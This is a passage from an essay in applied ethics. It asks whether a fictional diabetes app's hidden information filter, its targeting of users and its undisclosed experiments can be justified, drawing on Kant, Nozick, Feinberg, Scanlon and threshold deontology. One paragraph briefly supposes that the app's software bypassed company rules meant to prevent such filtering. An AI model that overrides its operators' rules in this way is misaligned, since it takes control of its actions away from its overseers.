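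2. A person can assent only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it.
3. A deceived person does not know what is going on.
4. So it is wrong to deceive her.

It makes no difference whether she would have agreed. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard imagines someone who steals your voter registration card and votes for the candidate you would have chosen. The result is the same, but he has still taken your vote. Even if all of Charlie's users would have welcomed the filter, the team took that decision away from them.

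*Lying, Deception and Kant* argues that Kant has to condemn deception without a lie, such as planting misleading evidence, for the same reasons he condemns lying. The filter could therefore be wrong on Kant's view even though most of what it shows is true. Korsgaard finds an even stricter standard in Kant, which also counts against withholding a fact, or just choosing what to emphasize, to make sure you get the reaction you want.

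Wright (2019) adds that consent has to be informed, and that people can't inform themselves without access to expert knowledge they can reasonably trust. A diabetic, for example, can't run her own clinical trials. If she hears that health apps hide disputes among specialists, she can no longer assume that specialists agree when an app mentions no dispute, even if that app hides nothing.

The experiments are wrong because Charlie doesn't ask users for permission, which is a slightly different objection from the one to the filter. On Korsgaard's test, people cannot assent to an action whose effect depends on their ignorance. The filter's effect does, at least partly, because users take the forum for a fair sample of the research. But a user's blood sugar will respond to a treatment plan in much the same way whether or not she knows that Charlie is unsure about it, so Charlie could run the same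 experiments with permission.

Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Korsgaard permits that lie because the murderer is trying to use your honesty as a tool. A patient who skips a blood test isn't trying to use anyone's honesty. Korsgaard allows lying to someone for their own good only where force would also be acceptable. Severe low blood sugar can leave someone too confused to look after herself, and a bystander might rightly hold her still and give her sugar. In that emergency, Charlie could perhaps lie to get her to drink some juice. But nobody would think it acceptable to hold down a competent woman and test her blood because she had missed a few tests, so on this view the team may not trick her into testing either.

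### Some influence is unavoidable

A ban on choosing what to emphasize seems impossible for a forum to obey. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and prominent defender of nudges, makes this point about presenting options in general. A list has to start somewhere, and people are more likely to read what comes first, so whoever designs the list influences its readers whether she wants to or not. If she leaves the order to chance or habit, the influence remains and nobody takes responsibility for it. Objecting to influence as such makes no sense, so critics have to say what is wrong with a particular kind.

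The Princeton story supports his view. The developers called the original forum neutral, but it already used an algorithm to favour the newest information, so changing the order was not in itself a move from neutrality to interference. New findings often come from small studies that later research overturns, so a newest-first list could mislead readers more than one that put the best evidence first.

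Sunstein's argument can justify having a ranking, choosing one because it helps people, and showing a calculated dose by default. It can't justify keeping true reports from users, because a forum can put an article in tenth place without removing it. It also can't justify targeting, because the newest-first list treated everyone alike. Sunstein and his co-author Richard Thaler accept that officials should not use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public, and the Benevolence Team released its new version without explaining the changes.

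The experiments are harder to judge, because Charlie has to recommend some plan to each user. If the evidence for two plans were equally good, choosing between them at random would be no more objectionable than choosing any other way. But plan B looked worse in the earlier example, so Charlie could have recommended plan A to everyone. It could also have told the users who got plan B why.

### Using one person to benefit others

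Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, gave the best-known argument against sacrificing some people for others in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People often accept a small loss to avoid a larger one, as when someone has a painful injection now to prevent an illness later. Nozick asked why a society should not do the same, by imposing costs on some of its members to benefit others more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* reconstructs it, his answer has roughly these steps:

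1. People lead separate lives, and there is no larger being that suffers one person's loss and enjoys another's gain.
2. So when someone imposes a loss on one person for the sake of others, nothing in her own life makes up for it.
3. To impose such a loss is to disregard the fact that hers is the only life she has.
4. So nobody may sacrifice her for others without her consent, however much good it would do.

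The conclusion is a side constraint, which is a limit on how people may pursue their goals, not a goal itself. Humanities LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* illustrates the difference with a man who could calm a violent mob by punishing someone he knows to be innocent. Doing so might reduce the total number of rights violations, but the side constraint still forbids it.

Charlie's experiments are close to what Nozick had in mind. If plan B is as bad as it looks, the users who try it are less likely to control their blood sugar that month, while later patients benefit from the results.

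The developers could reply that every user also gains from experiments on other people. Suppose a user spends one month on a plan that lowers her chance of success by 10 percentage points. For the other eleven months of the year, she follows a plan that raises her chance by 8 points, which Charlie discovered through earlier experiments. Over the year, she loses a tenth of a successful month and gains almost nine tenths, so she hardly seems to have been sacrificed.

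This would be a good reason for her to agree to the experiments, but it doesn't replace her agreement. In a passage from his book quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, Nozick considers someone who gains enough from a deal to accept it, but would refuse if he knew how the other party planned to use his contribution. Nozick thinks the other party is using him as a means. Charlie's users who resented the experiments may have been in this position. Those who would gladly have taken part were not, although on Korsgaard's view the team wronged them too.

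People can waive these rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boxer, who gives up her right not to be hit by agreeing to a match. The developers said that users had also waived their rights by signing the release forms. But signing a form for one purpose does not mean agreeing to everything in the small print. For example, someone who joins a gym to get fit has not agreed to a boxing match just because her membership terms mention one.

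The argument has less force against the filter, which is supposed to benefit the person whose reading it restricts. The exception is users whom Charlie mistakenly classes as high-risk. They lose information without benefiting, and the company accepts their loss because the filter helps others. The company doesn't use them as a means to that benefit, since the filter would work just as well if Charlie never misclassified anyone, but they still lose out for other people's sake. Nozick's argument doesn't apply to targeting people for extra help, because offering help doesn't sacrifice them.

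The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a utilitarian need not believe in a larger social being. She can hold that it is rational to reduce losses wherever they fall, and that someone who accepts an injection is only applying this principle to their own life. Nozick then has to insist that gains can make up for losses only within one life, which she denies. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". So the separateness of persons may be a good reason for side constraints without showing that they hold whatever the stakes.

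### Do the people who would die have rights too?

On the middle estimate used earlier, 200 more people would die each year if the company removed the hidden methods. A defender of the full system can argue that those people also have rights, including a right to health care, so the company would fail them by removing the methods.

*Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* (Schröder-Bäck, Duncan and colleagues, 2014) presents the philosopher Norman Daniels's argument for a right to equal access to the things that protect health. Daniels argues that people owe one another this access because they need health for every part of their lives, and their lives are equally valuable. Nozick would reject this argument because he thinks people's basic rights only forbid others to do certain things to them. But the argument is hard to dismiss on that ground, because many people believe that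 a society wrongs a sick person if it could treat her and lets her die.

Even if people have a right to health care, it does little to justify the filter. Such a right normally entitles a person to an offer of treatment, which she can refuse. If the 200 people are among the filtered users, the right belongs to the people whose reading the company restricts. If one of them says she would rather have the filter than run a greater risk of dying, the company should provide it, but it can't claim the right on her behalf without asking her.

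In the experiments, the people who benefit are mostly not the people who bear the risk, so their rights could conflict. But a right to care does not usually include a right to use other people. A man with failing kidneys has a strong claim to dialysis and a place on a transplant list, but not to the kidney of a stranger who hasn't offered it. Similarly, future diabetics may have a claim to have the research done, but Charlie can do it with volunteers.

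The right to health care is a much better defence of targeting. According to Schröder-Bäck and colleagues, Daniels considers health inequalities unjust if society could control their causes but fails to protect everyone's health as far as possible. Minority users, who benefited much less than others in the earlier example, could demand that the company seek them out and offer them more help.

They could not demand less information. Schröder-Bäck and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's autonomy or treat people unequally. The filter does both, since it restricts what some users, but not others, can read.

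The right also counts heavily against closing Charlie altogether. Users would lose care they had chosen and still wanted, even though the open version could provide it without the hidden methods.

### Authority over one's own life

The arguments so far concern what other people do to a user. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg starts from what is hers to decide. In Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, he compares a competent adult to an independent country. A country has the final say within its own territory, and other countries may not intervene just because they could run it better. The corresponding argument about persons is:

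1. A competent adult is sovereign over matters that mainly affect her, including her body, her privacy and the main decisions of her life.
2. Within that domain, her voluntary choice settles what may happen, even if it is bad for her.
3. So nobody may interfere there without her consent for the sake of her own good.

Mill thought people should generally decide for themselves, partly because they usually know what is best for them. Feinberg argues that this holds even for someone who doesn't, because a life belongs to the person living it. He insists on a right to make mistakes, and points out that someone who later regrets a choice may still be glad that nobody forced her to choose differently.

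Sovereignty does not come in degrees. One foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates the country's sovereignty, as fighter jets over its capital would, although the jets are more serious. A company that respected users' sovereignty could not excuse an interference by calling it slight. Feinberg does say that someone who wants to allow interference in trivial matters could narrow the boundary of sovereignty to protect only critical decisions. A user's choice of recipe might then fall outside the boundary, but her choice of medical treatment would not, and reports that specialists disagree about the treatment bear directly on that choice.

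*Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (Malm, 2005) describes Feinberg's target as coercive interference by the state. Charlie is not a state and coerces nobody, but Feinberg also discusses manipulation. He thinks manipulation is most obviously wrong when it is used to close off a person's options without her consent, and that sovereignty forbids this even when the aim is to give her more options later. So the team can't defend the filter by saying that a woman who keeps her eyesight will have more choices in life.

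The same argument applies to the experiments, because they affect a user's body, and to profiling users from their forum posts, because Feinberg's account also covers the choice of what personal information to disclose. It doesn't forbid a company from openly finding out who is struggling and offering help.

### Predictable mistakes

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks this view gives people's choices too much weight. She starts from research showing that people predictably underrate distant harms, expect to be luckier than others and let immediate temptation override plans they care about. Education and incentives help, but often not enough. If people want to stay healthy but keep acting in ways that will make them ill, stopping them helps them get what they want. Conly adds that we would rightly stop people who were about to ruin someone else's future, and she sees no reason to stand by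 while they ruin their own, especially if they will regret it when it is too late.

Many diabetics fit this description. They want to keep their sight and have installed an app to help, but they still skip the tests. Conly's argument could justify insistent reminders, and perhaps even a rule that Charlie will not calculate a dose until the user has tested her blood. Users would find the rule annoying, but they would know about it and could complain.

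The filter is harder to defend in this way. Conly argues for open restrictions, such as a ban on cigarettes, and a smoker who can no longer buy cigarettes still knows the truth about them. Hiding a scientific dispute leads users into a new mistake. It is also a clumsy remedy for poor judgement. At the invented rates used earlier, showing high-risk users an article about lifestyle instead of one about disagreement gets 8 more of every 100 to test on time. If the change never discourages anyone from testing, the other 92 do what they would have done anyway. The argument does not justify the experiments, which correct nobody's mistakes and mainly benefit other people.

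Even for open restrictions, Korsgaard would deny that mistakes weaken the claim to be left alone. She compares it to the right to vote, which citizens have because they live under the result, whether or not they are good at choosing governments. In the same way, a person has a right to run her life because it is hers. If Korsgaard is right, the psychological research is a problem only for those who, like Mill, defend liberty partly by claiming that people judge well. Conly can answer that this makes the right rather hollow for someone whose choices keep frustrating her own aims. Her answer has some force where the aim is clear, as with a woman who has told Charlie that she wants to test four times a day. But a missed test alone doesn't show that she has failed to do what she wanted.

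### Misinformed choices

A soft paternalist can defend some of Charlie's methods without rejecting Feinberg's view. Sovereignty protects voluntary choices, and someone who acts on a false belief about the facts has not fully chosen what will happen to her. Feinberg says that a person who is mistaken about a fact would welcome correction, but someone who disagrees about values or about which risks are worth taking would not.

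This is a good defence of correcting the false claim about obesity and of targeting the correction at people known to believe it.

The same argument counts against the half of the filter that hides true reports of disagreement. If a choice is less than fully a person's own when she lacks important information, hiding these reports makes her later decisions less her own. The team would be creating the kind of defect that is supposed to justify paternalism. The experiments have a similar fault, because they rely on users not knowing why they were given plan B, which a consistent soft paternalist would have to tell them.

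### Treating people as poor judges

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, two contemporary philosophers, locate the wrong of paternalism in the attitude behind it. Their accounts differ in detail, but both support an argument of this form:

1. A paternalist acts on the judgement that he can manage some matter better than the person whose business it is.
2. People owe competent adults treatment as equals who can run their own lives.
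3. Acting on that judgement, in a matter that is hers to decide, denies her this standing.
4. So paternalism wrongs her, even if it leaves her free to act as she likes and makes her better off.

Quong adds that the judgement must be about how well the person would decide with the relevant information. So it is not paternalistic to tell a diabetic about a new risk, but it is paternalistic to hide a report from her because she might draw the wrong conclusion.

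Korsgaard finds a similar idea in Kant, who thought that people owe one another a generous view of each other's reasoning. If someone seems to be making a mistake, others should look for the truth in what she thinks. She has a right to this, and she can't lose that right by reasoning badly. Korsgaard discusses a philanthropist who pretends to conduct a survey so that he can find people who qualify for his money. She disapproves of the trick, especially if he uses it because he assumes that people would otherwise lie to him. The Benevolence Team also meant well and hid its purpose because it expected people to respond badly to the truth.

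A doctor might reply that she has seen honesty do harm. Korsgaard describes a real case in which a physician told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die. The patient went home and killed himself, and the physician decided not to tell patients such things again. Korsgaard accepts that despair might have made the patient incompetent. But he might also have preferred a quick death to a slow one, and the physician could not treat the suicide itself as proof of incompetence. Charlie treats people in much the same way when they read about disagreement and then test less often. Some of them may have misunderstood the articles, but others may have learned that the benefit of frequent testing was less certain than they had thought.

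Targeting is especially vulnerable to this objection because it sorts users by how well the company expects them to behave. But targeting isn't insulting when Charlie asks a user whether test strips are too expensive for her, since the question treats her as having a reason for not testing. Quietly changing what she reads treats her reasons as unimportant.

### Does the objection apply to a machine?

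The automated version of Charlie described earlier could arrive at the same filter without anyone judging its users. The software predicts that a user will skip her tests, but it doesn't think it knows better than she does, and it has no opinion of her as a person. If paternalism requires such an opinion, the software can't be paternalistic towards her, and so can't insult her in that way.

Her other complaints would remain, because they don't depend on anyone looking down on her. She still doesn't know what is happening, which is enough for the argument from consent, and something she hasn't agreed to is still shaping a decision about her own body.

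Part of the insult remains too, because people decided to deploy the software. Suppose a shop tells its guards to search every customer on a computer-generated list. The guards may have no opinion about these customers, and the manager may never have seen the list, but a customer can still resent the shop for treating her as a suspect. Likewise, a company that lets software hide medical information whenever this improves users' blood sugar has decided that their own judgement of the information need not count. This attitude is less personal than a doctor's low opinion of one patient, but it affects far more people.

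The case would be different if the software had bypassed rules that the company had carefully set to prevent such filtering. The user would then have reason to demand repairs, and perhaps compensation, but the company need not have thought her judgment poor. So the objection can apply to a machine's owners, and its strength depends on what they intended or were willing to allow.

### Where the objections disagree

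| Objection | Filtered information | Targeting | Undisclosed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived people cannot consent | Strong, because the filter relies on users' ignorance | Applies if the company hides it | Strong, until Charlie asks permission |
| Nobody may sacrifice one person for others | Weak, except for users whom Charlie misclassifies | Does not apply to offers of help | Strong |
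| Adults have authority over their own lives | Strong where the information bears on treatment | Applies to profiles built from private information | Strong |
| Paternalism treats people as poor judges | Strong | Strong, if the company decides for users | Weak |

The objection about poor judges is weak against the experiments, since Charlie gives someone plan B to learn about the plan, not because it has a low opinion of her. She can complain about being made a research subject without being asked, but that is a different grievance from being thought incapable.

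A change that answers one objection can leave another untouched or make it worse. Suppose the company announced the filter prominently but gave users no way to turn it off. They would know about it and could leave the app, so the objection from consent would be much weaker. But 500,000 people would learn that the company did not trust them with news of scientific disagreement. The company could avoid singling them out by filtering everyone's articles, with a notice that the forum leaves out scientific disputes. This would be less insulting, but it would restrict what 5 million people read, most of whom the team had no reason to worry about.

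All four objections would allow a filter that stays off until a properly informed user turns it on, and experiments on volunteers who understand what they are agreeing to. None of them gives the company a reason to switch off the dose calculator.

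## Can a large enough health benefit override a right?

An absolutist about rights would forbid Charlie's filter even if it prevented a million deaths. Kant, an absolutist, endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Many people who believe in rights think this goes too far. A common alternative is threshold deontology, the view that people may override a right only when the good at stake is large enough. This seems to offer National Charlie's operator a defence, but the operator has to show how large the good is, and philosophers disagree about how to measure it.

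### Moore's threshold

The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a threshold deontologist in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about how Israel's security service interrogated terrorist suspects. As Larry Alexander (2000) summarises the view in *Deontology at the Threshold*, nobody may torture one innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, even though this would reduce the total harm. But if torture would save enough people, it becomes permissible, and perhaps a duty. According to Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Moore compares the right to a dam, which holds back bad consequences like water until they reach the top.

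The threshold could be the same for every right, or it could depend on how serious the wrong is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the second version with the example that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. This version is more plausible, because a single threshold of 1,000 lives would forbid hiding an article from one patient to save 999 people as firmly as it would forbid torturing her to save them. A varying threshold also favors the company, since misleading people is less serious than torturing them.

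But Moore's example has one victim and many people to save, whereas the filter misleads many more people than it saves. On the middle estimate, the hidden methods prevent 200 deaths a year. If the filter accounts for all of these, the company misleads 2,500 people for each death prevented. Most people would lie to one person to save a life, but they might hesitate to lie to 2,500.

The company might answer that wrongs to different people don't add up, because nobody suffers the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by the same reasoning, deaths don't add up either, since nobody dies more than once. So if the company counts all 200 deaths in its favour, it has to count all 500,000 deceptions against it.

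Threshold deontologists also tend to require that the danger is clear and that nothing else would prevent the harm. Cook quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who would keep to absolute restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them were "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". The company's estimates of the added benefit range from 10 to 500 deaths prevented a year, and narrowing that range would take years of trials.

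### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Alexander's best-known objection is that no particular threshold makes sense. If torturing an innocent person becomes justified when it saves 1,000 lives, why not at 900, or 2,000? Another philosopher, Anthony Ellis, illustrates the problem with hijackers who will blow up a plane carrying 400 people unless you murder someone. There could be 400 versions of this case, with the murder saving one person in the first, two in the second, and so on. Anyone who thinks the murder is wrong in the first version and right in the last has to believe that it becomes right somewhere in between. Ellis argues that there can be no reason for the change to happen at one point instead of another, because rights and consequences have no common measure.

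Cook replies that the threshold is a range. Violating the right is wrong below the range, optional within it, and required above it. He would find the edges of the range by averaging the considered judgements of people in a society. That method gives little reason why the threshold should be where people place it. Alexander has said that even if almost everyone settled on the number 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why their intuition should decide the matter. Cook also allows thresholds to differ between cultures, so Charlie's filter could be permissible in one country and wrong in another.

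*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a book on Alexander's work, has a better reply. It holds that the more stringent obligation always wins, on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to torture is more stringent than the duty to save three people, but less stringent than the duty to save some much larger number. The threshold is just the point where the duty to save becomes the more stringent one, so nobody has to add it to the theory. But the theory does need an account of stringency that doesn't assume which duty wins.

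This risks turning rights into one more harm to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a varying threshold may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism in which people give extra weight to wrongs they commit themselves. The extra weight can still change the result. Suppose, as before, that being misled for a year is as bad for each filtered user as losing nine hours of healthy life, or 500 QALYs in all. A utilitarian would subtract 500 from the 2,000 QALYs that the hidden methods add. Someone who gave the wrong ten times as much weight would subtract 5,000 and reject the filter.

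Vagueness is not a fatal problem for the theory either. There are children and adults, even though no particular night turns one into the other. But vagueness does make the theory less useful for deciding about Charlie, whose numbers may fall in the doubtful range. If the range for misleading 500,000 people ran from 100 to 1,000 deaths prevented a year, the filter would be wrong at 10 but optional at 200 or 500.

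### Odd results near the threshold

Alexander also argues that the theory has strange results once a threshold is set. Suppose that saving 100 lives justifies torturing one innocent person, and that a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs in several places. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 people are now in danger, so it seems the police have to stop, having tortured someone to save a single life. In another version, there are only 99 hostages, and the police reach 100 by luring a man in a wheelchair close to a bomb. The theory then permits them to torture the mother, and everyone survives, including the man.

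Cook answers that the police should judge the torture as one course of action that will save 100 people, so they may continue after finding the first hostage. Luring the man is a further wrong, and 100 lives are only just enough to justify the torture, so they can't justify both. These are sensible replies, but Cook adds that if the terrorist stopped talking after 50 hostages, the torture would never have been permissible, which means the police would find out only afterwards whether they had been entitled to begin.

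Charlie's operator could exploit a threshold much as the police do in the second case. Suppose the filter is permissible if it prevents 200 deaths a year, and it prevents 190. The company could pass the threshold by advertising until it had a little over 5 per cent more users. It would then be allowed to mislead the same people it had no right to mislead before the campaign, while a rival half its size would still have to be honest.

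A threshold expressed as a ratio, such as one death prevented for every 2,500 people misled, avoids this problem because growth changes both numbers. But an app that misled 5,000 people and prevented two deaths would also meet that threshold. Two deaths a year are not the kind of catastrophe Moore meant, so a ratio is closer to ordinary weighing of harms and benefits than to a limit that can be overridden only in a disaster.

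In Alexander's last case, the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister, although 100 lives justify torturing only one person. He asks whose right they have violated. Cook says the wrong is impersonal and is not a wrong to either of them. This gives up much of the point of rights, which is that particular people can complain when someone violates their rights. If Charlie's benefits justified misleading 400,000 users and the company misled 500,000, a better answer would be that all 500,000 can complain, because the company had no justification for a programme of that size.

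### One benefit described in three ways

The argument so far has counted deaths, but the same benefit can also be described by what it does for each user.

| Description of the yearly benefit | Whole system, compared with closure (5 million users) | Hidden methods, compared with the open version (500,000 filtered users) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cut in each person's risk of death | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
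| Average gain in healthy life per person | 17.5 hours | 35 hours |

The right-hand column shows the gain per person if all 200 deaths would occur among the filtered users. This gain is larger because the total is divided among fewer people. Only the gains in this column can help to justify the hidden methods.

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, shows that a large number of people at low risk can produce more disease than a small number at high risk. If a million people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stroke, about 1,000 of them will have one. If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 20 chance, about 500 will. A programme for the million may therefore prevent more strokes while barely changing each person's risk. Rose called this the prevention paradox. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* explains that it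 seems odd for a policy to be brilliant for a population but only marginally useful to each individual.

The paradox is no reason to give up on such programmes. Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006), in *Sick individuals and sick populations: 20 years later*, found that measures aimed at whole populations had helped the most deprived people, whom individual approaches had done less to protect. But the paradox affects what those who run a programme can expect from people in return. A user who could cut her risk of death by 1 in 2,500 might reasonably decline the filter because she dislikes having an app choose what she reads. The company can't infer from the 200 deaths that each user has a strong reason to accept it.

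### Do the numbers count?

Philosophers disagree about which row of the table matters. Their theories are mostly about whom to help when we can't help everyone, so they don't imply that anyone may violate a right. But a threshold deontologist needs a theory of this kind to decide how much a benefit counts.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, would not be persuaded by the top row. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006) recounts his example of someone with a limited supply of a drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek thinks the greater number alone is no reason to save the five, because none of them would lose more than David would. He cares about giving people equal chances, although Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that he doesn't require an equal chance for everyone.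 If Taurek is right, 200 deaths are not worse than one just because there are more of them, and no number of lives can serve as a threshold.

Pomona College's *Yes Numbers Count* (2019) applies to Taurek an objection that Jonathan Glover made to a similar argument. In Glover's example, people are stranded on rocks as the tide comes in. Taurek agrees that you have to rescue one person if nobody else needs help. But if two people are on one rock and one is on another, he would give both rocks an equal chance. The second person on the first rock then adds no reason to send the boat there, even though you would have had to rescue her if she were alone. On Taurek's view, a health ministry choosing between two honest apps would likewise have no reason to prefer one that saved 800 patients to one that saved 500 others.

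*Counting Years of Life* (2026) tries to keep the spirit of Taurek's view by looking at how many years each person can expect to live. If this means adding different people's years together, it relies on the kind of total that Taurek rejected.

### The transmitter room

In T. M. Scanlon's best-known case, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must do so at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, called contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time, and no single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's.

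Both sides of the argument about Charlie could use this case. The company could say that a user who would die without the filter is like Jones, and that users who miss a few articles are like the viewers. A critic could use the bottom row of the table, where each filtered user gains 35 hours, and say that the person like Jones is a user who goes blind because the filter hid a warning, and that no number of 35-hour gains can outweigh her loss. The company's comparison is also flawed because the viewers only lose some entertainment, whereas the company deceives its users.

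Comparing people one at a time has unwelcome results when the smaller losses are also serious. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, contrasts Jones's case with a choice between saving one person from death and saving many from paraplegia. A strict one-by-one comparison favours the person who would die, however many others would be paralysed. A diabetes programme that used this method would have to prevent one death rather than any number of amputations.

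### Claims too small to count

Limited aggregation is an attempt to save both Jones and the people facing paraplegia. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which *On Limited Aggregation* breaks down into steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
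3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

The reason for the fourth step is that some preferences would be indecent. No one may save their own finger instead of a stranger's life, so no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death. Mann (2026) defends this kind of view, holding that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a premature death. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing harms*, explains that for a consequentialist the answer depends on which outcome is worse, so enough headaches could in principle outweigh a life.

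Limited aggregation gives Charlie's users surprisingly little protection. If being misled is as bad as losing nine hours of healthy life, a person who loses ten years by dying loses about 10,000 times as much. The misled users' claims would then be irrelevant, so even 500,000 of them would have no weight, whereas the utilitarian counted them as 500 QALYs. A defender of rights would say that Voorhoeve's third step measures only well-being, and that the right not to be deceived is stronger than the harm of deception alone would justify.

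The philosopher Joe Horton raises what he calls a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. Either a losing group can overtake the winners even when the winners gain more and stronger claims than it does, or two losing groups can win when combined. In an invented example of the second problem, losing a toe is relevant to losing a foot, and losing a foot is relevant to dying, but losing a toe is not relevant to dying. In this example, 20 toes matter as much as one foot, and 100 feet as much as one life.

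Suppose a health service chooses to save two lives over one. In a separate decision, it chooses to save a million toes over 1,000 feet, because 1,000 feet matter only as much as 20,000 toes. Now suppose it has to make both decisions at once, by choosing between two packages. One saves two lives and a million toes, and the other saves one life and 1,000 feet. The toes no longer count, because there is now a life on the other side. The 1,000 feet matter as much as ten lives, so the service chooses the second package, even though it rejected both parts of that package when it decided on them separately.

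Hart argues that the dilemma is not fatal. It would still trouble a regulator, who might reject two of Charlie's functions separately and then have to approve them together.

### Judging by prospects

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends ex ante contractualism, a view that takes account of how many people are affected without adding up their gains. It judges a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the view favours the policy that satisfies the strongest individual claim, and the strength of a person's claim depends on the policy's expected value for them.

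On this view, the lower rows of the table matter. If each user loses the equivalent of nine hours to the filter but can expect to gain 35, the filter improves her prospects, so she has no complaint about them. The number of deaths prevented still matters because it affects everyone's chances. If the filter prevented only 20 deaths, each user would still lose nine hours but could expect to gain only three and a half, so every user could complain.

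Ex ante contractualism also suggests one way of handling the prevention paradox. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, sees the paradox as a conflict between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk. Suppose a health service can either cut the risk of death by 1 in 5,000 for 5 million people, saving 1,000, or cut it by 1 in 2 for 1,000 very sick people, saving 500. Ex ante contractualism favours the sick patients because each of them stands to gain far more. John finds that it fits people's intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that it can fit them all.

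One serious problem is that the view would permit killing some people in experiments to save others. Suppose Charlie secretly picked 100 of its 5 million users at random each year for an experiment that killed them, and used the results to save 1,000 others. Each user would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed by the experiment and a 1 in 5,000 chance of being saved by its results. The policy would improve everyone's prospects, but it is hard to believe that the 100 victims would have no complaint. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues more generally that contractualists, and many others who don't judge acts by consequences alone, would find some of the view's implications very hard to accept. The paper recommends judging risky policies "ex post", by how they actually turn out for people.

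People harmed by a risky policy also seem to deserve compensation, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why. If a user went blind because the filter hid a warning, the company could tell her that the filter had been a good bet for her at the time, but that would not seem to settle what it owed her.

Judging by outcomes also has drawbacks. If only the strongest complaint about the outcome counted, it would be hard to justify letting people drive for convenience, because some driver will kill someone this year, and the victim will lose far more than anyone else gains from driving.

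### When the people wronged are the people helped

In Moore's example, the police torture one person to save others. Paternalism is different because the people it wrongs are largely the people it helps. Each user whose information is filtered loses some of that information but gets a lower risk of death in return.

This makes it plausible that many filtered users would agree to the filter if someone explained it to them, but their answers would depend on what they knew about themselves. If Charlie has wrongly classed 100,000 of the 500,000 as high-risk, as supposed earlier, the filter gives those people no benefit and reduces the others' risk by 1 in 2,000. A user who doesn't know which group she belongs to has reason to accept the filter for the average reduction of 1 in 2,500, but that reason doesn't apply to a user who knows that she always tests on time.

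It is harder to presume that people would agree to the experiments, where one user gets the plan that looks worse and most of the benefit goes to later patients. If everyone used Charlie for years and took equal turns, each person might expect to gain overall. But a frail 84-year-old could take her turn and die before she benefited from anyone else's, and someone about to leave the app could also miss out on that benefit.

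The use of old hospital records is even further from a fair exchange. A person whose record helps train the dose calculator may not have diabetes, in which case she bears a small risk that her record will leak and gets nothing in return. She might agree out of generosity, but the company can't assume she would. Forum posts fall in between, because Charlie uses them to advise the people who wrote them as well as to learn about others.

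A threshold deontologist could therefore set a lower threshold for the filter than for the experiments or the records. A wrong seems less serious if the person gains from it and would probably have agreed. But the company would still be overriding her right, because hypothetical agreement is only a prediction about what she would say. Someone who actually consents decides what others may do to her, has a chance to ask questions, and can usually change her mind.

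Doctors sometimes act on what a patient would have wanted. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger after a car crash because the patient can't answer and waiting would kill him. If he were awake, the surgeon would have to ask him, however sure she was of the answer. Charlie's users can answer, and asking them need not defeat the filter's purpose, because a user can agree to have scientific disputes left out without learning what each one is about.

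The prediction will also be wrong about some people. If 90 per cent of the filtered users would agree, 50,000 would not, and the company can't tell who they are without asking.

The more confident the company is that users would agree, the less it gains by not asking them. Suppose it asked all 500,000 users, left the filter off unless they turned it on, and 90 per cent did. If the filter worked as well for them as the secret one does, and those who refused were at no greater risk than the rest, it would prevent 180 of the 200 deaths. The secret filter would prevent only 20 more, and those 20 alone would have to justify overriding users' rights. If knowing about the filter halved its effect, the voluntary version would prevent 90 deaths and the secret one 110 more.

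## What happened when real health programmes were challenged?

Charlie is fictional, but officials, doctors and companies have faced similar decisions about whether to stop four real programmes: a hospital checklist that used no AI, a model trained on the medical records of almost everyone in England, a phone app for kidney doctors, and a service that helped strangers comfort one another.

### The Michigan checklist

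A central line is a thin tube that doctors insert into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria can travel along it and infect the blood. American hospitals had about 80,000 of these infections a year in the 2000s, with up to 28,000 deaths, according to Hospital Infection Control's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down* (2008).

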